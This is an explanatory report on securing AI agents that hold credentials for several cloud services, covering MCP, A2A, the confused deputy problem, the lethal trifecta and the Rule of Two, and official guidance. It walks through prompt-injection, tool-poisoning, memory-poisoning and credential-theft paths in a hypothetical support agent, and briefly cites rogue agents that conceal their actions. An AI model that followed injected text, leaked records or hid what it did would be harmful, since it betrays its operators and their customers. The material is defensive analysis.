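# Security of AI agents that act across multiple cloud services: threat surface and known attack paths

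## How an AI agent comes to hold keys to several clouds

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model produces text, the software carries out any action specified in the text, and the result goes back to the model so it can produce the next step. Companies use agents to answer support requests, write code and analyse data, which often involves products from several suppliers. A firm may keep customer records with Amazon Web Services (AWS), sales figures with Google Cloud and source code on GitHub. An agent that works with all three needs credentials for each, and its security depends on what text reaches the model and what those credentials permit.

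*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes the cloud as the dominant place to run agents and names Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Databricks among the companies that sell the hosting. It also lists the parties behind a single agent: a cloud operator that runs the machines, a model provider, an agent provider that writes the prompts and code, tool providers that run the services the agent calls, and users who supply the data. All of them shape what the agent does, and one party rarely controls every part.

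### A support agent and its parts

A hypothetical company runs a support agent on AWS. The agent reads customer tickets, a shared mailbox and internal logs. It can query a customer database in AWS, a data warehouse in Google Cloud and a private code repository on GitHub. It can also post to a public issue tracker and send email. When a customer writes that a data export fails, the agent looks up the account, finds the error in the logs and the faulty function in the code, files a public bug report and replies to the customer.

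*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, memory, tools and the environment it works in. The model reads the task, plans the steps and picks the actions, but it can only produce output for other software to act on. Tools are functions the agent can call. Some only fetch information, for example by querying a database, and others change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email. Memory holds notes and records of earlier work, sometimes across many sessions.

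The harness is the software around the model that runs the tool calls, holds the credentials and applies approval rules, such as requiring a person to confirm every outgoing email. It runs in an execution environment, usually a virtual machine or a container, and code the model writes may run there too. Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent-hosting service, gives each session its own small virtual machine.

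AWS's ready-made harness checks the structure of a request but does not inspect the meaning of prompts, according to AWS's *Security and access controls*. Anyone who gets past the sign-in can reach every tool the customer has configured. The harness also accepts "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts that it fetches from storage or a code repository, and treats their content as trusted. AWS makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection.

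### One tool call, from the model's output to the log

The harness has to give the model a list of tools before the model can call one. A common way to build that list is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and donated to a Linux Foundation fund in December 2025. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, so it does the harness's job. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the same machine or over the internet. The host creates a separate client to handle its connection to each server.

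According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the client requests a server's tool list, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and required input format. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one registry that the model can access. A server can later change its list and notify clients that have subscribed to such changes.

Suppose a customer who was charged twice now submits a ticket. The model reads the ticket along with the registry and outputs a short structured text that names the database tool and gives an account number. This text has no effect until the harness parses it, applies whatever approval rule covers the tool and passes the call through the client to the database's MCP server. The server sends AWS a request with a credential attached. AWS checks which identity the credential belongs to and whether that identity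 may perform the action. The ticket is not part of this check. AWS then returns the customer's record, and the harness adds it to the text that the model reads next.

AWS records such requests in a service called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each record of a call to AgentCore contains the caller's identity, the time, the source IP address and the response status. A separate log stores the commands that callers run in a session, and an investigator can match the two by request ID to learn who called the agent, when, and which command ran. To find out which sentence in which ticket led the model to its choice, she needs the harness's record of the conversation, if the company kept one.

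The identity in the log may not be a person's either. AWS notes that when callers sign in to its harness with ordinary AWS credentials, the harness does not pass the user's identity to the tool calls. When they sign in through OAuth, a standard for delegated access, the harness can pass it on, and the tools can then work with the user's own permissions. This is called on-behalf-of access, and it limits the agent to what the user is allowed to do. Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit that employee's permissions, as Observer reported. The support agent fits that rule badly because a customer who files a ticket has no account in the data warehouse. The agent has to query the warehouse under its own identity, with permissions broad enough to answer any customer's question.

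### Four ways to get access, and what a leak costs

Security teams use the term "non-human identity" for an account, key or token that software uses. The support agent has several because each service it uses grants access in its own way.

For the issue tracker, the agent uses a static API key, a string that an administrator created once and copied into the agent's settings. Anyone who obtains the key can use it. How long it works depends on the issuer. AWS's long-term access keys do not expire, so a leaked one works until somebody notices and disables it. Static keys are easy to find on developers' machines partly because local tools read them from there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs MCP servers that run on the user's machine to take their credentials from the environment, meaning values set on that machine, which can include static keys.

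The mailbox and the code repository use OAuth grants. An administrator consents to the agent's access, and an authorization server, the component that issues tokens, gives the agent an access token to attach to each request. This is normally a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, from any machine, until it expires. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens without going back to the administrator. A thief who copies only the access token loses access when it expires, but one who has the refresh token, and the application's own secret where the provider requires it, can keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token expires or someone withdraws the grant. Agents need refresh tokens because their tasks, as the Agentic AI Foundation (the fund that now looks after MCP) points out, can run for a long time across several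 systems, while OAuth deployments often assume short interactions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) somewhat limits the damage a stolen token can do. The client must name the server for which it wants a token, and a server must neither accept nor pass on tokens issued for any other server. A token stolen from the mailbox server should therefore not open the repository server, though it still opens the mailbox. But authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the standard without checking tokens at all. And when an agent needs another permission in the middle of a task, under MCP the client requests it together with those it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access it still needs, but a token stolen late in a long task may give more access than one stolen at the start.

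The agent reaches the customer database through an execution role, the cloud identity under which its code runs. The code gets the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address that programs on the machine can call, so nobody has to paste a key into the settings. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that on AWS's ordinary virtual machines, the service replaces these credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. AgentCore works in a similar way, and AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM" can fetch the credentials. That includes code the model has just written in response to something it read.

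The credentials also work away from the machine if the caller has the matching access key, secret key and session token. According to AWS, they last from a few minutes to several hours; an older white paper, which AWS now keeps for historical reference, gives a range of 15 minutes to 12 hours. Nobody can extend them beyond their original term or, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, revoke them early. However, AWS evaluates the role's permissions on each request, so an administrator can make a stolen copy useless by cutting those permissions. The short lifetime protects much less against an attacker who still has code running inside the virtual machine, because that code can request credentials from the metadata service again.

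The data warehouse in Google Cloud relies on federation, in which one cloud accepts an identity that another system vouches for. The agent presents proof of its AWS identity, and Google Cloud exchanges it for temporary credentials. AWS offers the same arrangement in the opposite direction. Its main attraction, described in AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, is that the identities stay outside AWS and nobody has to distribute long-term keys with the application. This leaves no permanent key to leak from a settings file, and stolen temporary credentials work only until they expire. But an attacker who controls the agent in AWS can request new credentials for Google Cloud as often as the agent can, so a break-in at one provider becomes a break-in at both.

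### Agents that hand work to other agents

The company might also let its agent pass refund questions to a payment firm's agent. The two could communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 and transferred to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A in terms of four objects. An Agent Card is a file that gives an agent's name, abilities, address and authentication method. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. Messages carry text or data between the agents, and an Artifact is a task's output.

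An agent using MCP sees the individual tools it may call. Under A2A, the support agent sees the agent card and the task's progress, but not the payment firm's tools, memory, model or plan. The 2025 A2A specification requires the receiving side to authenticate every request, and it provides for tasks that need further credentials midway, for instance to reach a tool on the user's behalf. Authentication identifies the agent on the other end of the connection, but that agent may still pass along hostile content it has just read.

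### Hostile text and the threat surface

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because the ticket, the tool descriptions and the company's own instructions all reach the model as text. Kim and colleagues classify its forms by the attacker's position. In direct prompt injection, the attacker can write to the agent's own input, as a customer in a live chat can. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read while working, such as a web page or a document, without ever talking to the agent. Instructions planted in the support agent's tickets and emails are indirect, since the agent reads these as material to process. Kim and colleagues consider indirect injection the most constrained position for an attacker, but also a highly realistic one.

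Tool poisoning puts hostile instructions into a tool's description or output. Because the MCP host merges all descriptions into one registry, a poisoned description from the issue tracker's server reaches the model even when the task concerns only the database. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the host enforces this boundary. This isolation limits what a server can read, but the host must separately control what the server's text can lead the model to do with other servers' tools.

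An attacker can also do harm without giving the agent any instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection as a separate category, with examples such as a harmful software package or a false value for a payment. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not catch a wrong bank account number.

These definitions give the following map of the support agent's threat surface, which is every part through which an outsider might influence the agent or profit from it.

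| Part | In the support agent | How it can be exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tickets, shared mailbox, internal logs | Anyone can send a ticket or an email; logs often repeat text that visitors typed into a form |
| Tool servers | MCP servers for the database, warehouse, repository, tracker and mail | Whoever runs or alters a server writes descriptions and results that the model reads |
| Credentials | AWS role, federated access to Google Cloud, OAuth grants for mail and code, static key for the tracker | Code in the virtual machine can fetch the role's credentials; copied keys and tokens work elsewhere |
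| Memory | Notes on customers and past cases | A false note from one ticket can steer the handling of later ones |
| Other agents | The payment firm's refund agent | Its answers enter the model's text, and its inner workings stay hidden |
| Build pipelines | The agent's code, software packages, container image and skills | An altered package or skill runs with the agent's authority |
| Logs | Conversation records, cloud audit logs | Conversation records can hold customer data and secrets; an attacker who can edit logs can hide an intrusion |

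Internal logs appear twice in this map, as something the agent reads and as evidence after an attack. Memory is harder to classify than it looks in the table. Kim and colleagues place memory poisoning with attackers who already have access inside the agent, a case they consider the most severe but less practical. If an agent writes its own notes from tickets, however, an outsider could poison its memory through those tickets.

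The harness's settings need as much scrutiny as its inputs. AWS warns that if the company's application lets callers choose the model configuration, a caller can send the agent's signed request, including its session credentials, to any address. Callers who can choose the skills can supply their own instructions and scripts.

### What several providers change

Most of these exposures would exist with a single cloud, but additional providers make them harder to contain, partly because each provider checks only its own permissions. AWS controls whether the agent's role may read the customer database, Google Cloud controls access to the warehouse, and the issue tracker controls whether the key may post in public. Each can apply its rules correctly, but none has a rule about reading a record in AWS and then publishing it on the tracker, because none handles both steps. Only the harness handles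 both, which makes the agent a candidate for the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

Each provider's logs are also separate. An investigator can use a request ID to match two AWS logs with each other, but not with logs from Google Cloud or GitHub. She has to match those by time and account name, and the same agent has a different name in each service. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large enterprises will need to govern agents across clouds and applications as one environment, while the vendors' control systems remain separate. "I don't think the industry has fully solved that problem yet," she said. This is her judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with how the credentials work.

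The separation between services causes the most delay when access has to be revoked. If the company suspects that an attacker controls its support agent, someone has to remove the role's permissions in AWS, remove the trust that lets Google Cloud accept the AWS identity, withdraw the OAuth grants at the mail provider and at GitHub, and delete the tracker's static key. No single command does all of this, and each step happens in a different console and may need a different administrator. Federation helps a little, because an agent that has lost its AWS identity can no longer obtain new credentials for Google Cloud, but those it already holds may work until they expire. If the static key is overlooked, it keeps working.

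## Why an agent can be turned against its owner

The confused deputy problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy (1988) illustrated it in *The Confused Deputy* with a story he called nearly true. It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and could name a file for it to write debugging notes to.

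The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write any file in that directory. The billing records were stored there too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

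Every component had worked as designed. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but he could give its name to the compiler, which did. Hardy dates the error to when the staff added the licence, because the compiler's code had been correct until then. The compiler now had authority from two sources, its licence and the customer who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The licence is an example of ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program holds because of where it runs and uses without naming them for each request.

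The support agent has a counterpart for each part of the story.

| At Tymshare | In the support agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| The customer who runs the compiler | Anyone who writes a ticket or an email |
| The file name the customer supplies | The text of the ticket, which may name an account, a file or an address |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The AWS execution role and the agent's other credentials |
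| The billing file | Other customers' records |
| The operating system, which checks the licence | AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub, which check the agent's identity |

The agent is a more dangerous deputy than Tymshare's compiler, whose code let the customer choose only the file and fixed everything else. Someone who writes a ticket that the agent reads may influence which tool the model calls, with what values and in what order.

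### Permission lists and capabilities

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some people had good reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but it would then need updating for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two, and permissions also covered more than file access.

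An access list, which records who may use each file, would solve only part of the problem. The staff could protect the billing file by leaving the compiler off its list, but the compiler must be on the list for the statistics file because it writes the statistics. A customer could therefore still destroy the statistics file by naming it as the place for his debugging notes. Hardy hints that this file needs protection too, but leaves the reader to work out why the list fails. The list records whether the compiler may write to the file, but not whose request the compiler is carrying out.

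The permissions of a cloud role have the same gap, since AWS checks the role and never the ticket behind the request.

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file instead of the file's name. He couldn't give it one for the billing file because he has none. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. In the support agent, the harness could create a reference to the sender's own record when a ticket arrives, and give the database tool that reference instead of a general right to look up accounts. Another customer's account number in the ticket would then have no effect, because the number doesn't grant permission.

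But capabilities prevent misuse only if the program uses each reference for its intended purpose. A compiler does so reliably because its programmers wrote separate lines of code for the statistics and the notes. A model chooses its next action after reading everything as one text. If it holds references to a customer's record and the public issue tracker, a hostile ticket might still lead it to copy the record into the tracker, because its capabilities allow it to read one and write to the other.

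### Instructions and data in one text

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. It argued that retrieving text for a model blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing untrusted text resembles running a stranger's code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary cloud service, where programmers fix the logic in advance and keep it separate from the data.

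Database software once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the application pastes it into its own command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models may never have such a fix. A model does not separate data from instructions and only predicts the next token (a small piece of text). David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

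A system that only predicts tokens can still learn distinctions, such as the one between French and English, and it could learn to treat a quoted email differently from its owner's request. But it has no mechanism to enforce that distinction when an attacker looks for exceptions.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, made the idea of separation precise. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, a task s and data d, and add a short extra instruction x, called a probe. Their separation score is

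sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and E is the average over many examples. The task might be to judge the mood of a product review, with a probe asking what a group of crows is called. A model that separates the two inputs well should answer the question only when it is part of the task. A program that simply joins its inputs into one string receives the same text in both cases and scores exactly zero. Real models should fall between the extremes, according to Zverev and colleagues. Even a high score would leave a security problem, however, because it is an average, and an attacker needs only one wording that works.

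A June 2026 preprint claims to prove that the problem has no solution inside ordinary models. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the same conversion for the owner's instructions and a stranger's text. They then ask how well anyone could infer the source of a piece of text from the numbers alone. If both sources are equally likely, the smallest possible error rate is

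P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even a perfect detector would be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Next, they point out that the stranger's text enters the computation that selects the model's action, as it must if the model is to answer questions about that text. Finally, the same content has endlessly many wordings and encodings, of which training can cover only a finite number. They conclude that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and never on its encoding.

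The proof has three weak points. First, the overlap is certain for single tokens, since the word "the" has the same embedding everywhere, but Pant and colleagues only assume it deeper in the network, where a word's representation also depends on its context. Second, finite training cannot guarantee good behaviour on every wording, but the proof concludes from this, without justification, that some wording makes the model misbehave. Third, the property proved unattainable is not quite resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every hostile instruction, however worded, would satisfy it.

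An ordinary model still has no built-in barrier between the two kinds of text, and good behaviour on known examples does not prove that training has created one.

### Could training or markers create the boundary?

Some of the remedies that Zverev and colleagues survey put markers around untrusted text, and others train models to follow instructions only from certain places or to rank them by source. Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can type the markers too, but software can prevent this by stripping markers from incoming text before the model reads it. A stronger design gives every piece of text a tag that no user can write and preserves that tag throughout the network. Pant and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover such designs, but argue that a model could know the source of every token and still let untrusted text influence its actions. This applies to tags as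 well, because the model's training determines how it uses them.

According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a real solution would let the model learn facts from untrusted content but never let that content change its goals, its permissions or its rules for using tools. Markers and training may make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees this separation.

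*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture is based on a long record of broken defences, but it could be wrong. The paper also argues, independently of this conjecture, that agents often need to follow instructions they find while working, such as a tool's description. For example, when a customer writes "please send the export again", the support agent should do so. Even if the model could separate instructions from data perfectly, the system would still need permissions to determine which requests this customer is entitled to make. The paper therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing the limits in the software around it.

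### Goel's model of authority

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the agent's authority. He argues that risk arises when the agent has more authority than the task requires and the excess reaches the outside world through the tools, particularly when untrusted text influences the agent. He assumes that the agent is benign but fallible, that attackers can influence only what it reads, and that the cloud services work as designed, so none of the risks he describes requires a software bug.

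Goel, who works at Microsoft, sorts the risks into six classes, and each of them can arise in the support agent.

| Goel's class | What goes wrong | Example in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability–intent mismatch | A tool can do more than its purpose requires | The database tool can change records, although most tickets require only reading |
| Ambient authority leakage | Anything that runs in the environment inherits its credentials | A script the model wrote to read an attachment can use the AWS role |
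| Indirect secret exposure | Secrets escape through logs or error messages | The agent copies an error message that contains a key into a bug report |
| State persistence and propagation | A change outlasts the session | A false note in memory affects how the agent handles later refunds |
| Prompt injection and instruction override | Text that the agent reads redirects it | A ticket leads the model to look up somebody else's account |
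| Composition and chaining | Harmless steps combine into a harmful sequence | The agent reads a private record and then files a public report |

Goel says the classes overlap, and one attack can fall into three or four of them. Prompt injection gives an attacker influence over the agent, while several of the other classes describe what the attacker can then reach. Composition also fits his general condition poorly. The support agent needs to read customer records and to file public reports, so neither permission is excessive, but together they are enough for a leak. Goel illustrated four of the classes in a small experiment of 80 runs but offers no formal proofs.

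He also points out that an agent can have authority that its own permissions don't list. An agent confined to a sandbox may be able to start a build pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases software, and the pipeline may hold credentials for production systems. A useful estimate of P has to include whatever the agent can cause other systems to do.

### What each user gains through the agent

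Let P(agent) be everything the agent's credentials permit and P(user) everything a particular user could do without the agent. An agent that works under its own identity offers every user P(agent), subject to any limits the harness adds. The authority gap is the part of P(agent) that lies outside P(user). On-behalf-of access offers only the actions in both sets, P(agent) ∩ P(user).

Suppose the company lets employees use its agent, which can read the customer database, the data warehouse and the code repository. A new support clerk has permission to read only the database and the staff calendar. If the agent uses its own identity, she can reach all three stores through it. With on-behalf-of access, she can reach only the database, because she has no rights to the other two stores and the agent has none to the calendar. Goel describes the same gap in an enterprise assistant, where an attacker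 who takes over an employee's account can request material the employee could not have opened. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise distinguishes a valid credential from authority for a specific action, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

Intersecting the agent's permissions with the user's protects the company from its users, but much less from the people who write what those users read. If a senior engineer asks the agent to summarise a ticket, any hostile instructions in the ticket operate with the engineer's permissions. David C recommends a stricter rule, taken from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The agent would then keep only P(agent) ∩ P(user) ∩ P(author), and every further author could shrink the set again. This is safe, but after reading a stranger's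 email, the agent could do almost nothing until it started afresh.

The agent has to handle customers' tickets under its own identity, but the harness can restrict each query to the records of the customer who sent the ticket, much as a capability would.

The intersection also doesn't prevent sequences of actions that cross providers. If an employee may both read a customer's record and post on the public tracker, the intersection includes both actions, so the agent can still do one after the other.

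### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. The transfer may be hard to notice, because the stolen text can be in the web address of an image that is loaded or a link that the user clicks.

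Willison notes that when researchers report such attacks, vendors usually block the route by which the data leaves. A company can do this when it controls the whole product. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers through MCP may assemble the trifecta without any supplier knowing, and then no supplier can block that route.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. It lists three properties:

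- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these within a session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. The support agent needs A to read strangers' messages and B to answer questions about accounts, so the practical choice is to restrict C by having an employee approve each outgoing email and bug report. Meta concedes that a person may approve a warning without reading it.

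Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session. For example, it may browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. By the end, the agent has had all three properties, but never in an order that would let an attacker's text make it read private data and then send it out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the Rule of Two for including changes of state, because the trifecta concerns only stolen data. In a later addition, he objected that the rule's diagram treats an agent with untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) as safe if it lacks access to private data (B), although that combination can do harm on its own. For example, such an agent could follow a hostile ticket and delete every open report on a public tracker.

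Neither test works well when several agents share state. One agent might browse the web and write notes, which gives it A and C. Another might treat those notes as trusted and work with private data and email, which gives it B and C. Each agent stays within the Rule of Two, but an attacker's web page can influence the second through the first one's notes. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that one application's model might write an injection into memory that other applications use. Forough and colleagues note that a single rogue agent can poison the reasoning of a whole group.

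### Counting the support agent's paths

The trifecta also allows a rough count of the ways data could leak. Outsiders can write to two of the support agent's inputs (the tickets and the shared mailbox). The agent has three sensitive stores (the customer database, the data warehouse and the code repository) and two exits (the public tracker and outgoing email). A leak needs one of each, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of input, store and exit. In one of them, instructions in a ticket lead the agent to copy a warehouse table into a public bug report.

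The mailbox could count as a fourth store, because its old messages may hold private data. That would raise the count from 12 to 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. Counting the internal logs as a third input would instead raise it from 12 to 18. Each new connection can combine with the existing ones, so an administrator who adds one harmless-looking data source may create several new combinations.

Removing a connection reduces the number of combinations in the same way. If the company stops the agent from reading the mailbox, 6 of the original 12 combinations remain. Closing one exit also leaves 6, while removing one store leaves 8. The count doesn't show which of these is best, since one store may hold far more valuable data than another. It also leaves out damage that needs no exit. For example, if the agent's role allows it to delete customer records, an outsider might be able to trigger a deletion through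 either of the two inputs.

The company could instead split the agent in two. A reader agent would handle tickets and mail but have no access to any store or exit. It would pass its findings to a worker agent, which would have the stores and exits but never see the original messages. Neither agent would have all three parts, so no direct combinations would remain. But the worker acts on the reader's findings. If the reader can write free text, its summary may include hostile instructions from a ticket, and all 12 combinations remain possible through the messages between the agents.

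A stricter design would let the reader send only an account number and a problem chosen from a fixed list. This leaves little room for hostile instructions, but an attacker can still put another customer's account number in the ticket. The worker would then look up the wrong record with its own permissions, as Hardy's compiler opened the wrong file. To prevent this, the harness has to take the account from the sender's verified identity and ignore the number in the text.

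Before any attack happens, this kind of analysis can reveal a path from something an outsider writes to something the company wants to protect, but it cannot measure how often attackers use that path or how often they succeed. For example, the support agent's count is 12 whether its model follows half of the hostile instructions it receives or one in a million.

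## Threat catalogues, literature reviews and official guidance

Security teams often use published lists of threats to decide which of an agent's exposures to deal with first, because counting attack paths only shows where the exposures are. Practitioners, academics and government agencies have all written such lists, borrowing heavily from one another.

### OWASP's list of ten threats

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list numbers the threats from ASI01 to ASI10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, credit it to hundreds of contributors, while Tenable (2025), a security company, says over 100 experts contributed. A review board also gave feedback, and its members included people from AWS, Microsoft, Oracle, the Alan Turing Institute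 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as well as the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example that OWASP names |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak, a data theft through an email assistant |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q, AWS's assistant |
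| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | An attack through GitHub's MCP server |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT, an open-source agent |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False memories change the agent's later behaviour | An attack on the memory of Google's Gemini |
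| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Faked messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through connected systems | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts against its purpose | Replit, a coding platform |

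Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the entries respond to incidents and that "these are not theoretical risks", but their announcement gives examples for only six of the ten entries. An example may be a researcher's demonstration rather than an attack on a company. They report thousands of consultation comments but no count of incidents, so the numbering of the entries is not evidence that goal hijacks happen more often than rogue behaviour.

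The list is voluntary, and its influence comes from other organisations that build on OWASP's work. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that AWS and Microsoft refer to or embed an earlier OWASP catalogue of agent threats. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links entries from the new list to an AI governance framework for the finance industry.

### Two reviews of the research

Kim and colleagues surveyed 128 papers from 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 51 present attacks, 60 defences, and the other 17 cover both or study particular cases. They favoured leading security and machine-learning conferences but included preprints, industry white papers and public vulnerability records. The totals describe what researchers have studied, which may differ from what attackers do. Kim and colleagues note that most attacks still depend on people to work out the path by hand, so the literature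 mainly covers paths that somebody thought to try.

The survey arranges seven risks in a rough sequence. An agent first takes in material from many untrusted sources. The model may then follow the wrong instructions, let data flow from any input to any output, or act on something it has made up. The last three risks are the resulting harms, which are leaked private data, unauthorised changes and exhausted resources. Kim and colleagues trace EchoLeak through this sequence, from a malicious document in an email to unconstrained data flow and then data theft. The sequence is more useful for analysing attack paths than a flat list because it separates the cause of an attack from its result.

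Their table of defences lists ten representative works on checking an agent's outputs, nine on tracking how data flows through it, and one on managing its credentials. These are selected examples, so they don't measure the whole field, but they suggest that researchers have given much less attention to the credentials an agent holds for several clouds.

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026) draws on a smaller set of more than 20 studies, industry reports and standards. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, the point of entry, the conditions the attack requires and how long the attacker keeps access. It also divides goals into enablers, such as gaining privileges, and outcomes, such as stealing data. One type of attacker it covers has taken over an outside service that the agent relies on. For the support agent, this attacker could control the mail account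 and send instructions through a channel the agent trusts.

Dehghantanha also proposes measures, including an "unsafe action rate", that a team could calculate from records of an agent's behaviour. These would let teams compare agents, which a catalogue cannot do, but they are so far only proposals.

Both reviews build on OWASP's earlier list for language-model applications and on MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Kim and colleagues also took some of their search terms from OWASP's names for risks, which made their search less likely to find threats that OWASP had overlooked. When a review and a catalogue contain the same category, therefore, they are not independent evidence for it.

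### What government agencies ask for

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance sorts risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

One of its invented scenarios closely resembles the support agent. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer tickets and look up accounts, and connects a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission checks made when it started, even though circumstances have changed, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should need a fresh check for every request, and from there reach neighbouring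 agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, the minimum permissions for its task, and credentials that expire when the job is done. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. The agencies also recommend separate roles for agents that coordinate, agents that read and agents that act.

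Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This would rule out the support agent, which reads customer records and sends email to outsiders. The same guidance also recommends controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring several agents and a person to agree. These controls seem intended for companies that use agents for riskier tasks, since a company that follows the most restrictive advice would have little use for them.

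The US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the partners, published its own information sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), later that month. It covers eight problem areas, from access control to missing audit logs, and makes nine recommendations. Several of the problems concern what the protocol leaves to developers. For instance, MCP does not require them to rotate or revoke tokens, and it has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. A server that a user has already approved can often change its abilities without new approval.

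The NSA also describes MCP as reversing the usual pattern in which clients request data from servers. That description fits only part of the protocol, because the client still sends the request in an ordinary tool call.

NSA recommends dividing tools into zones according to the sensitivity of their data. The company would keep tools for public data separate from tools for private data. The support agent needs both, so the company would have to split it. To stop one half from passing hostile text to the other, NSA tells developers to treat every output, even from a tool they have checked, as untrusted input to the next step. It also recommends a proxy that limits where data can go, signed messages with an expiry time, and regular scans of the company's own network for unauthorised MCP servers. It cautions that security proxies made for MCP are still immature.

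The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another partner in the joint guidance, separately told organisations in May not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It supported this advice with practices from a standard by the European body ETSI, such as giving an agent the least access for the shortest time.

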